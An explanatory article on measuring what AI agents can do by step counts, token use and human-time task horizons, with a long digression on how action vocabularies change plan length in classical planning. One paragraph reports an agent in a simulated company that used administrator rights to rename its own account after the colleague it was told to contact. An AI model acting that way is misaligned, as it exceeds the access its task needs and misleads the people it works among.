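# Step counts and task horizons as measures of what AI agents can do

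## What counts as a step, a task and a long task

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that runs in a loop: it acts, sees the result and acts again. Unlike a chatbot answering one question, an agent that books a flight or repairs software needs this loop, and may repeat it a few times or several thousand. Researchers often measure how capable an agent is by the length of the work it can do. Some count the steps it can complete in a row before it fails. Others measure how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks it can finish. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, took the second approach in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They estimated that GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a person two seconds, and that o3, a model from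 2025, had the same chance on a task that takes a person about 110 minutes.

### One bug, counted seven ways

Some of METR's test problems came from its own code. In one, a plotting program stopped with an error message that a file or directory did not exist.

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The scaffold, which some researchers call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and the loop it acts in. The scaffold gives the model the bug report and a list of permitted commands. The model writes a command, such as a search for the name of the failing program. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another command, which might open a file, rerun the program to reproduce the error, change a line or run the tests. The loop ends when the model issues a special command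 that submits the repair.

Hartmann and Koller (2024) formalize this loop in *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents*. A task has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and a transition function $T: S \times A \to S$, which gives the state that each action leads to. It also has a starting state $S_0$ and a goal specification $G$. For a bug fix, $G$ specifies the states of the code in which the program works. In many tasks the agent sees only part of the current state. When repairing software, for example, it knows the contents of only the files it has opened. Many of the actions in a software repair therefore gather information without changing the code.

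A task also needs a check of whether the repair worked. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in popular Python projects, uses a suite of tests that the agent cannot see, as *HE-SNR* (2026) describes. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) counts a SWE-bench problem as solved only if the repaired code passes every one of those tests, so a partial repair is a failure. The agent's own claim of success does not count. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For measurement, then, a task consists of a starting state, an instruction and a check.

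Suppose the agent fixes the plotting bug in twelve turns. The last row of this table holds real measurements from METR, and the other rows are invented for illustration.

| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Model calls | 12 |
| Tool calls | 14 (twice the model opens two files at once) |
| Tokens the model reads | 90,000 |
| Tokens the model writes | 2,400 |
| Clock time | 4 minutes |
| Changes outside the agent's private copy of the code | 1, the submitted repair |
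| Human time | 5 minutes for a maintainer of the code, 81 for an outside contractor |

The token figures need explaining. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and a typical scaffold sends the whole history back to the model at every turn. Let the bug report and instructions take 2,000 tokens, and let each turn add 1,000, of which the model writes 200. Over $n$ turns the model then reads

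$$2000\,n + 1000\cdot\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens, which makes 90,000 for twelve turns and 324,000 for twenty-four. Twice the steps, 3.6 times the tokens. Two agents can therefore look close on one count and far apart on another.

Real runs vary much more than this arithmetic suggests. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 SWE-bench bugs. Of a model's four runs on a bug, the one that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. They also compared token use with experts' estimates of how long a developer would need for each bug. The two rankings agreed only modestly, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. Among bugs that the experts put at under fifteen minutes, 6.7% used more tokens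 than the average bug rated at over an hour. Human time therefore can't be reliably converted into machine effort for single tasks.

*Timeout Cascades* defines a step as one model action together with the tool execution that follows. Bai and colleagues call much the same unit a round. By this definition, the plotting repair took twelve steps. How much a single step achieves depends on the action vocabulary, the set of actions used to describe and count the agent's behaviour. When a user takes part, it is also unclear whose steps to count. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark in which a user keeps adding requirements and corrections, reports one run with 27 user messages, 332 tool calls by the user to inspect the work, and more than a thousand steps by the agent.

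### Ninety-eight actions, two of which mattered

Most of the twelve steps in the plotting example contributed something, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) opens with a run in which hardly any did. An agent in a simulated software company has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository is, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent has administrator rights in the company chat and uses the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It writes a message to Alex but sends it to another employee, and it spends its last 81 turns noting that no reply has come. The run ends after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under its new name.

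This run is 98 steps long if each agent action counts as a step, and its released log has 201 events. But the agent changed something outside itself only twice, when it renamed the account and when it messaged the wrong person, and those two changes account for the whole failure. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single step count defines a long task. They call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends materially on retaining state, keeping dependencies in order or recovering from trouble across repeated interactions. This definition is sensible, but it can't be used to rank agents because it doesn't include a number. It does help explain how benchmarks can be long in different ways. Vending-Bench, which simulates a vending business, takes more than 20 million tokens of mostly simple decisions, while RE-Bench gives agents up to eight hours for difficult research engineering.

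Wang and colleagues had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, in which several agents pass work among themselves, and trace each failure back to its origin. In the 88 runs from the Who&When collection, the fatal error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In 72% of all 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

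The exact fractions are uncertain because an AI model, Claude, annotated the runs, with one instance per run, and the study reports no check of its agreement with human annotators using the same protocol. Human labellers had earlier marked the step they considered decisive in each Who&When run, which is slightly different from the step where the error originated. Claude's origin was within one step of theirs in 59% of cases. Where the two differed, Claude's was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11, so errors would enter somewhat later than 18% if judged by the human labels.

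### Required and realized length

A step count can describe a task or it can describe a run. The required length of a task is the fewest steps that solve it in a given action vocabulary. In Hartmann and Koller's notation, with $A$ as the vocabulary,

$$L^{*}_{A} = \min\{\,n : \text{some } a_1,\dots,a_n \in A \text{ lead from } S_0 \text{ to a goal state}\,\}.$$

The realized length is the number of steps an agent took in a particular run. A successful run can never be shorter than $L^{*}_{A}$, but it can be much longer. Wang and colleagues note, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into eighty. Measuring task length from the log of that run would make the task appear four times as long as it is. If a better agent then did it in twenty-five steps, the task would appear to have shrunk.

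Repetition often inflates step counts. Wang and colleagues found step repetition in 33 of their 95 failed runs. Bai and colleagues found that an agent kept viewing and editing the same files in its costlier runs on a bug. For several of the more expensive models, around half of all file actions were repeats. Failed runs can also have too few steps, since an agent may give up after five steps on a task that needs twenty.

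Required length is also hard to pin down because it depends on what the solver already knows. For the plotting bug it is arguably two steps, changing the faulty line and submitting, but only for someone who already knows which line is faulty. Everyone else must find the line first. METR's two timings of this bug show a similar effect in people, since one repair took 5 minutes and the other 81, and both got a full score. These are single timings, but across the problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Required length is clearest in puzzles, where the solver sees the whole state from the start.

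### More steps as strength, fewer steps as skill

People use step counts to measure either how much work a task requires or how much work an agent did to complete it. More steps count in the agent's favour in the first case and against it in the second. Completing a task that requires 200 steps shows more than completing one that requires 20, but if two agents complete the same task, the one that takes fewer steps does it more skilfully. METR's time horizon uses length in the first way. *CrossSWE* (2026), a benchmark of changes that span several code repositories, uses it in the second, listing the average number of steps beside its pass rate, together with tokens and dollars. A report that an agent kept going for a thousand steps is ambiguous unless it also describes the task, because the job may have been enormous or the agent may have spent most of the time waiting for someone.

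The demand reading needs the required length, or a stand-in for it such as human time. The cost reading only makes sense among runs that succeed, and *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) shows why. Removing the planning component from a scaffold cut one model's median run, that of Nemotron-3 30B, from around 40 turns to 5. This was not a gain in efficiency, because the share of runs that ended without a single edit to the code rose from 27.8% to 68.6%. The same change raised the median for a larger model in the same family from 74 turns to 108, and that model almost always edited something. The scaffold therefore has to stay fixed too, or the comparison is partly between scaffolds.

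Bai and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison of token use. They ran eight models on 500 bugs with the same scaffold. Across all 500, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per bug than GPT-5. A gap remained on the 230 bugs that all eight models solved, so harder problems cannot explain it.

Evaluators limit an agent's steps, time or spending, so a low pass rate can reflect wasted steps as well as a lack of ability. *Timeout Cascades* stops an agent after 250 steps or two hours, and *CrossSWE* stops one after 300 steps or $10. An agent that would have reached the right repair on step 310 fails under either rule, even though it was able to solve the task.

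### Where the idea of grading AI by task length came from

Kwa and colleagues credit the AI researcher Richard Ngo with proposing to describe AI in terms of human time. They also point to similar concepts in two earlier reports by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, which used quite different units.

Carlsmith (2020) wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. He measured computing speed in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs per second, and thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He left the question of what it would take to train such a system to his colleague Cotra, who used his estimate as an input to her own forecast.

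Cotra's report, also from 2020, did contain a horizon. Training a model takes a certain number of data points, and she needed to estimate how much computation each would take. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she explained "effective horizon length" as how long a model does things in series before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once. A model that plays StarCraft may need to play a ten-minute game first, and one that works on a hard mathematics problem may need an hour. Her unit was the "subjective second", as quoted from the report in AI Futures Project's *Beyond the Last Horizon*. If reading a word takes one such second, feedback from a ten-minute game takes 600 times as much computation. Cotra's horizon therefore describes how a model is trained, not what a finished agent can do,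 and a longer one makes training more expensive.

In 2023, Ngo proposed calling a system a "t-AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time $t$ to do the task. Here $t$ is the time the human experts have, not the AI's running time. A one-second AGI would have to match people at tasks such as recognizing objects, and a one-month AGI at tasks such as writing large software applications or making scientific discoveries.

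METR's 2025 paper also measures tasks in human time, but it differs from Ngo's definition in nearly every other way. Ngo compares an AI with experts on most cognitive tasks, and the AI must beat most of the experts when they have a deadline of $t$. METR used 170 tasks, largely from software and machine learning, and measured how long successful people took to finish them. An AI's horizon is the length of the tasks on which it has a 50% chance of passing a check. An AI with a one-month horizon in METR's sense therefore need not be a one-month AGI in Ngo's, and Kwa and colleagues make the same point about their own forecast, which covers only software tasks.

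## How the choice of actions changes the number of steps

Counting steps requires deciding what counts as one step, which METR avoided by measuring tasks in human time. The required length $L^{*}_{A}$ has a subscript because changing the action vocabulary $A$ can change the length of a task, even when the starting state, the goal and the check stay the same. Researchers in AI planning worked on this problem decades before language models existed, and their results also apply to agents that choose between mouse clicks, tool calls and whole programs.

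### Operators, plans and plan length

Classical planning is the branch of AI in which a program works out a complete sequence of actions in advance. It describes the world through facts that are either true or false, such as "block B is on the table". An operator is an action with preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the action, and effects, which are facts that the action makes true or false. For example, a robot hand can pick up block B only if B is on the table, nothing is on top of B and the hand is empty. Afterwards, the hand holds B. A plan is a sequence of operators that leads from the initial facts to a state where all the goal facts are true. Each operator's preconditions must be true at the point where it occurs in the sequence.

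Plan length is the number of operators in the plan. Lipovetzky and Geffner, in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, give every action a cost of 1, so the lowest-cost plan is the shortest. This is a convention, and the resulting length depends on which actions the domain defines. Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, use the standard version of Blocksworld, a toy domain of stacked blocks. It has four kinds of operator: picking a block up from the table, putting it down there, lifting it off another block and stacking it on one. Moving a block from one tower to another takes two of these operators, but it would take only one if the domain had a single "move" operator instead.

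### Ten discs in 3,069 steps, or in one

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with discs stacked on one of them in order of size and the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a disc on a smaller one. In *The Role of Macros in Tractable Planning*, Jonsson (2014) writes the rule as a precondition that a disc can move from one peg to another only if all smaller discs are on the third peg.

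That precondition fixes the length of the solution. Before the largest of $n$ discs can move, the other $n-1$ must stand on the spare peg, and afterwards they must move again to end up on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the fewest moves for $n$ discs, then

$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1,$$

which gives $M(n) = 2^n - 1$, or 1,023 moves for ten discs. But that is only the count in single-disc moves.

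| What counts as one action | Steps for ten discs |
|---|---|
| Lifting, carrying or placing a disc | 3,069 |
| Moving one disc | 1,023 |
| Moving a tower of nine discs, or moving the largest disc | 3 |
| Writing a program, or running it | 2 |
| Writing and running a program | 1 |

An engineer programming a robot arm might use the first row. The last two rows describe a language-model agent with a code interpreter, which can print every move by running a recursive program of a few lines. Experiments that test language models on this puzzle usually ask for single-disc moves. A model that has to write out every move has a very different task from one that can run code.

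### Macro-operators and options

A macro-operator is a fixed sequence of operators treated as one action. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, traces the idea to a 1968 paper by Saul Amarel on the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, and its first implementation to STRIPS, an early planning program. *Reformulation Techniques for Automated Planning* (2023) explains that planners encode a macro-operator in the same form as any other operator, with its own preconditions and effects. The macro-operator therefore appears as a single step in the finished plan.

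Korf wanted macro-operators for puzzles such as Rubik's Cube, where a player must disturb pieces that are already in place to position the next one. Each of his macros may disturb earlier pieces but restores them by its end. For the Eight Puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame, he used a table that lists the macro for moving each tile to its goal from each position it might be in. The solver locates each tile in turn, looks up the macro and applies it, without searching for a sequence of moves. The table has 35 macros, and a solution uses at most seven of them but contains 39.78 single moves on average. The full Rubik's Cube has 238 macros. Because the cube has only twenty movable pieces, a solution never needs more than twenty macros, but it takes 86.38 turns on average.

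Those counts of seven or twenty steps are low because Korf's program did the search earlier, when it built the table. Korf found that learning all the macros takes about as long as solving a single instance without them. So a low step count measured in macro-operators partly reflects what the solver has already stored.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has a more flexible version of the same idea. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as a set of states in which it can start, a policy that picks an action in each state, and a condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. In the paper's example of opening a door, the option can start only where there is a door, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops when the door is open. A macro-operator is an option whose actions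 are a fixed list, and a single action is an option that always stops after one step.

Sutton and colleagues tested options on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Each attempt to move one cell up, down, left or right succeeds with probability 2/3. There are also eight hallway options, each of which takes the agent from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two exits. When the goal was a hallway, two rounds of a standard planning calculation over the options found the best route from every cell, while two rounds over single moves reached only the cells within two steps of the goal.

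The number of single moves in an option varies, because the agent may slip several times on its way to the exit. Larger actions alone are also not always enough to complete a task. When Sutton and colleagues put the goal in the middle of a room, no finite number of hallway options could solve the task, because those options stop only at hallways. The researchers had to add the single moves back.

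### How far the count can move

Suppose a coarse vocabulary $C$ contains all the actions of a fine vocabulary $F$ together with some macro-operators, and each coarse action expands into at most $k$ fine ones. Then

$$L^{*}_{C} \;\le\; L^{*}_{F} \;\le\; k\,L^{*}_{C}.$$

The left side holds because any fine plan is also a coarse plan. The right side holds because expanding every action in the shortest coarse plan gives a fine plan at most $k$ times as long, and the shortest fine plan cannot be longer than that. When moving a nine-disc tower counts as one action, $k$ is 511 and the coarse plan has three steps. The bound allows up to 1,533 moves, but the shortest fine plan takes 1,023 because the middle step moves a single disc.

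Rubik's Cube is a milder example. If a half turn of a face counts as one move, any cube can be solved in at most 20 moves. Korf (1997) reported that this was believed to be true, and Tomas Rokicki and colleagues later proved it by computer. If a half turn counts as two moves, the worst case is 26 moves. Here $k$ is 2, but the worst case grows by less than a third.

Nothing limits $k$, though. Anyone can define a macro-operator that expands into the entire solution of a task, and the task then has length 1.

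Other measures of length behave better. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. That also depends on a choice, the programming language, but only up to a constant. For any two general-purpose languages $U$ and $V$,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c_{UV},$$

where $c_{UV}$ is the same for every string. The reason is that one can write an interpreter for $V$ in the language $U$, once, and put it in front of any $V$ program. The interpreter may be long, but its length doesn't grow with $x$.

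Plans written as plain lists get no such guarantee, because a list can't define a sequence of moves once and reuse it. If a plan uses a macro-operator of $k$ moves $n$ times, a list of single moves needs $nk$ entries for it, while a program that defines the macro once and calls it $n$ times needs closer to $k + n$. For the Tower of Hanoi, Jonsson's planning algorithm stores the solution for each smaller tower as a macro, then builds the solution for the next size from two of these macros with a single disc move between them. It needs at most nine macros per disc, so no more than 90 for ten discs and 180 for twenty. The plain list for twenty discs has over a million moves.

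### Two agents change places

A macro-operator shortens only the tasks that contain its sequence of actions. This affects comparisons between agents, which would change little if every task shrank by the same factor.

Suppose agent X can solve only task 1, which takes ten operators, and agent Y can solve only task 2, which takes twenty. Y is ahead if we compare the longest task each can do. But task 2 consists of filling in five similar forms, with four operators for each. If someone adds a macro-operator that fills in one form, task 2 takes only five operators.

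| | Single operators | With the form macro |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 (only X solves it) | 10 | 10 |
| Task 2 (only Y solves it) | 20 | 5 |
| Agent ahead | Y | X |

Neither agent has changed, and each still solves exactly what it solved before.

By the inequality above, a task that is more than $k$ times as long as another in fine actions is also longer in coarse ones. In the example, $k$ is 4 and the tasks differ by a factor of 2, so their order could reverse. When $k$ is 511, or when agents write programs, the gap would have to be very large to guarantee that the order stays the same.

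### Minecraft, code and clicks

Published step counts for making a diamond tool in the game Minecraft depend on what counts as an action. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained an agent that plays with keyboard and mouse at twenty actions per second. In *Video PreTraining* (2022), they report that the task takes a proficient human more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. Counted in gathering and crafting skills, a diamond pickaxe takes about thirteen steps: collect logs, make planks, sticks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, make a stone pickaxe and a furnace, mine iron ore, smelt it, make an iron pickaxe, mine diamonds and make the diamond pickaxe. Each skill therefore takes about 1,800 keyboard-and-mouse actions on average, though finding diamonds underground takes far longer than making sticks.

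*Voyager* (2023) used a different set of actions, with GPT-4 writing short programs that call ready-made functions for moving, mining and crafting. It obtained a diamond tool in one of three runs, after 102 rounds of prompting. Those rounds include exploration and failed programs, so 102 is a realized length, whereas the thirteen skills are close to a required one.

Agents that write code show the same effect on office-like tasks. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) compared models that called one tool at a time with models that acted by writing Python, which can call several tools and loop over the results. The models that wrote Python needed up to 30% fewer actions, and their success rate was up to 20 percentage points higher. The higher success rate means that the larger actions changed how the models performed as well as how their steps were counted. A model that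 writes a loop has fewer chances to lose track of which items it has already handled, because the computer runs the repeated steps.

Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, kept the tools the same and changed only how often the model intervened. One kind of agent chose a tool call, saw the result and chose the next. The other wrote out all its tool calls in one pass and replanned only if a call failed. Both answered questions from databases and Wikipedia with about the same accuracy, but the second kind used between a third and a half as many tokens. One example asks whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. Answering it takes four tool calls: look up Google, look up Instagram, find Instagram's parent and compare. If each model call counts as a step, the first kind of agent takes at least four steps and the second takes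 one, provided no tool call fails. The Google lookup doesn't depend on the other calls, so the longest chain of dependent calls is three. Otani and colleagues report the length of this chain, or depth, separately from breadth, which is the total number of calls divided by the depth.

The number of steps in a task depends on the agent's interface to the computer as well as on the agent. Hartmann and Koller describe benchmarks in which agents click and type, call a program's functions directly, or write code. One task in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, is to play a Spotify playlist long enough for the day's workout. Suppose the user has eight playlists. With a mouse, the agent might open each one and go back again, which takes sixteen clicks before it plays anything. With single function calls, it might list the playlists, fetch each of the eight and start one, which takes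 ten steps. AppWorld lets agents write Python, so a single program with a loop could do the whole task. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, agents control the mouse through Python, so even one step can include several clicks.

Researchers who test agents on video games have to choose how long a step lasts. Atari games run at 60 frames per second. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind had their agent choose an action on every fourth frame and repeat it in between, so five minutes of play took 4,500 decisions instead of 18,000. They used every third frame for Space Invaders, because the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible to an agent looking at every fourth frame.

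### Fixing the vocabulary, or taking the shortest plan

Evaluators could count every agent's steps in one agreed vocabulary, which works well within a single puzzle. Single-disc moves, for example, are as good a unit as any for comparing eight discs with ten. But evaluators would still have to decide which vocabulary is right, and the choice can change the result. Each column of the table with agents X and Y uses a fixed vocabulary, yet the two columns rank the agents differently. A fixed vocabulary also gives odd results for agents that write code. If an evaluator unrolls a ten-disc Hanoi program into single-disc moves, the log will contain 1,023 steps for an agent that made one decision.

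Across domains, there may be no common set of actions to count, since one agent writes database queries and another walks through a simulated kitchen. METR avoided this problem by measuring how long tasks take humans instead of counting actions. Counting elementary computing steps doesn't help much, as Hernández-Orallo (2018) points out in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*. If a program checks its input at every clock tick, its step count depends on how fast the clock ticks, even while the program is only waiting. His solution is to let programs sleep and exclude sleeping time from the count.

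Taking the shortest plan deals with a different problem, that of wasted steps. It still leaves the vocabulary open, and "shortest" can mean different things in different vocabularies. Korf's macro table for the Tower of Hanoi gets the smallest disc to the goal peg first, then the next smallest, and so on. Each macro has to move the small discs out of the way and put them back, so the macro for disc $i$ takes $2^i - 1$ moves. Ten discs then take ten macros, which contain

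$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} (2^i - 1) = 2{,}036$$

moves, nearly twice as many as necessary. Someone who counts macros will prefer this to the 1,023-move solution.

### Weighting each step by its alternatives

There are usually more large actions to choose from than small ones, a drawback that a step count doesn't measure. *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines* (2020) explains that a macro-operator tends to have more arguments than the operators inside it, and so many more instances. With twenty blocks, an operator that involves two of them has 380 instances, while a macro that involves four has up to 116,280. Planning researchers call the question of whether macros are worth the extra choices the utility problem. *Macro-FF* (2011), a planner that learns its own macros, addresses this problem by considering only macros whose actions all appear in a rough draft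 of the plan.

This suggests weighting. If an agent has $b_i$ alternatives at step $i$, let the step count for $\log_2 b_i$ bits, and let the length of the plan be

$$D = \sum_i \log_2 b_i .$$

A forced step, with only one option, then adds nothing, which seems right. In the Tower of Hanoi there are three legal moves in every position, or two when all the discs are on one peg, so the 1,023 moves come to 1,621 bits. If we split each move into lifting, carrying and placing, and allow only lifts and carries that lead to a legal move, placing is always forced and the total is 1,534 bits. The split triples the plain count but lowers the weighted one by only about 5%, so weighting works rather well when actions are split into smaller pieces.

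Counting the alternatives at each step, in bits, does not correct for macro-operators, which combine many moves into one action. If the only actions in the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi are moving the nine-disc tower and moving the largest disc, the three steps have two, three and three alternatives, and the plan comes to 4.2 bits. The larger actions removed more than a thousand choices and added almost none, so counting alternatives makes up for hardly any of the reduction in steps.

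The 1,621 bits also overstate how hard the puzzle is. They correspond to about $10^{488}$ possible sequences of moves, but each of the ten discs is on one of three pegs, so the puzzle has only $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ positions, and nearly all of the sequences revisit positions many times. A search that records the positions it has reached will visit each one at most once and find the shortest solution in a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer. In general, the number of possible sequences multiplies with every step, even when the number of different situations stays the same.

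### Planning width

Lipovetzky and Geffner proposed a measure that takes this into account. It is based on a search that starts from the initial state, tries every action, and keeps a new state only if it contains a fact that has never been true before. This search is very fast, but it may discard a state it needed. More careful versions keep states that contain a new pair of facts, or a new triple. The width of a problem is, roughly, the smallest size of combination that guarantees a shortest plan. More exactly, there must be a chain of combinations of at most that size, from one that is true at the start to one that implies the goal, in which any shortest plan for one combination becomes a shortest plan for the next by adding one action. With $n$ facts and width $w$, the number of states kept grows at most as $n^w$.

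Width can stay small while plans get long. Clearing a block with ten others on top of it takes 19 operators in standard Blocksworld, and clearing one with a hundred on top takes 199. The width is 1 in both cases, which fits the intuition that the second job is longer but no harder to figure out. Lipovetzky and Geffner split planning benchmarks into 37,921 problems with a single goal fact each. Averaged over the domains, their search solved 37% by looking only for new facts and another 51% by looking for new pairs of facts. Within two hours per problem, it solved 34,627 of them, while ordinary breadth-first search solved 8,762.

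Planning width also depends on the choice of actions, so it doesn't fully fix this problem with step counts. *General Policies, Serializations, and Planning Width* (2020) notes that the definition of width works whatever language the actions are written in. But width still depends on which actions are available, because each link in the chain that defines it is one action. Bonet and Geffner set the width to 0 for any problem solvable in one step, so adding a macro-operator that solves a task reduces the task's width to 0.

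Less drastic macros can also lower the width, as in the Tower of Hanoi. Jonsson's description of the ten-disc puzzle has 30 facts, one for each disc on each peg. A shortest plan has 1,023 moves and needs a chain of 1,024 different combinations of facts. Only 435 single facts and pairs are possible, so the width is at least 3. If a macro moves the nine-disc tower as one piece, the plan has three actions and the chain needs only four combinations. Pairs are enough for these, and the width is 2. The same counting shows that width and length are loosely related, since for any fixed width the shortest plan can grow only polynomially with the number of facts.

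Bonet and Geffner ask whether the low widths of so many benchmarks come from the problems themselves or from how people encoded them. They connect low width to general policies, which are rules that solve every problem in a class optimally. Width is low when an agent can follow such a rule by keeping track of only a few facts at a time. This makes low width look less like an accident of encoding, but "optimally" again means in the fewest actions, which depends on the actions the encoding provides. The guarantee also concerns simple goals, and Blocksworld with arbitrary goals has no upper limit on its width.

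### Difficulty as the effort of finding a solution

Hernández-Orallo starts from the solver's program instead of the plan. He defines the difficulty of a task as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find an acceptable way of doing it, including the steps for trying out candidates and checking them. One version of this builds on Kolmogorov complexity. If $L(\pi)$ is the length in bits of a program $\pi$ and $S(\pi)$ the number of steps it runs for, the difficulty is the smallest value of

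$$L(\pi) + \log_2 S(\pi)$$

among programs that do the task well enough. The formula comes from a search method devised by Leonid Levin. There are about $2^{L}$ programs up to length $L$, and running each for $S$ steps takes $2^{L} \cdot S$ steps in total, whose logarithm is $L + \log_2 S$.

If a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi is 80 characters (640 bits) long and uses 20 computing steps per move, the difficulty is about 654 for ten discs. It is about 664 for twenty discs, although the solution is a thousand times as long. Counting lifting, carrying and placing separately would add at most $\log_2 3$, or 1.6. A new programming language changes $L$ by no more than a constant. This repair comes closest of all to removing the effect of the vocabulary, because multiplying the number of steps adds only a little to the total.

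The constant can still be large. In a language with a built-in instruction for the Tower of Hanoi, most of the 640 bits disappear. The measure also assumes a solver that starts with no knowledge and tries programs blindly. A difficulty of 654 means $2^{654}$ computing steps, but a solver that already knows how to search has only 59,049 positions to look through. Hernández-Orallo allows for solvers that learn from earlier attempts, so the result also depends on how many attempts they get.

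Hernández-Orallo's measure also needs a pass mark. In one of his examples, an animal or a program sees two boards and must choose the one with fewer dots. A program can do this without counting, by checking random points on each board and choosing the board where fewer of them land on a dot. It is right 86.75% of the time with 100 points per board, 74.6% with ten and 57.5% with one. The amount of computation the task requires depends on which accuracy counts as a pass. The measure can also fail for a single problem, because a program can simply store the answer. If the only question in a test is 1252 divided by 626, the shortest solution is to print 2. A macro-operator that expands into a whole solution stores the answer in the same way. Hernández-Orallo therefore defines the difficulty of one problem only relative to a larger class of problems.

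He also distinguishes finding a method from carrying it out. A solver that knows the recursive method for the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi doesn't need to find one, but if it can move only one disc at a time, it still has to make 1,023 correct moves.

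## From reliability per step to the length an agent can sustain

Suppose an agent already knows how to solve the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi and gets each single-disc move right 99.9% of the time. If one wrong move ruins the attempt, it completes all 1,023 moves with probability $0.999^{1023}$, or about 36%. At 99% per move, it would finish about once in 29,000 attempts. We can therefore estimate how long a task an agent can complete from its reliability per step, provided that real agents fail in the way this calculation assumes.

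### When one mistake is fatal

In the simplest model, each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one failure is fatal. An agent then completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Its step horizon at a success rate $s$ is the number of steps at which that probability has fallen to $s$:

$$p^{h_s} = s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Success per step | Step horizon at 50% | at 80% | at 99% |
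|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Each row has a tenth of the error rate of the row above, and horizons about ten times as long. On a test of single steps, the move from 99% to 99.9% would be a gain of less than one percentage point.

The step horizon also depends on the action vocabulary. If every ten steps are grouped into one, an agent that was 99% reliable per step is $0.99^{10} \approx 90.4\%$ reliable per larger step. Its chance of finishing a 69-step task is still about 50%, but the task now counts as 6.9 steps ($0.904^{6.9} \approx 0.5$), so the step horizon drops from 69 to 6.9. In general, grouping $k$ steps replaces $p$ with $p^k$ and divides the horizon by $k$.

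Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, applied the same formula to language models in 2023, with single tokens as the steps. As *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) summarizes it, if each token is wrong with probability $e$, an answer of $n$ tokens is right with probability $(1-e)^n$. In the plotting example, the agent wrote 2,400 tokens. At one error per thousand tokens, only 9% of repairs that long would contain no error. Models often write correct programs longer than that, so either their error rate per token is much lower or most wrong tokens don't make the finished program wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* adds that the formula is exact only if errors are independent, whereas a language model reads its own earlier output as it writes.

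### Ord's half-life

Length in human time does not change when someone groups the steps differently. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate in human time. The hazard rate is the chance of fatal failure in the next step or minute, given none so far. If it is constant, success falls exponentially with the length $t$ of the task:

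$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon. Ord calls it the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. An atom that has survived for a thousand years is no more likely to decay in the next minute than a new one, and an agent halfway through a task would likewise be no more likely to fail than one just starting.

Ord wondered why an agent that can do a day's work can't finish a two-day task by doing a day's work twice. According to the model, this is because doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

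A constant hazard also fixes the ratio between horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 = 0.322$ times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of 39 minutes and a 99% horizon of 104 seconds.

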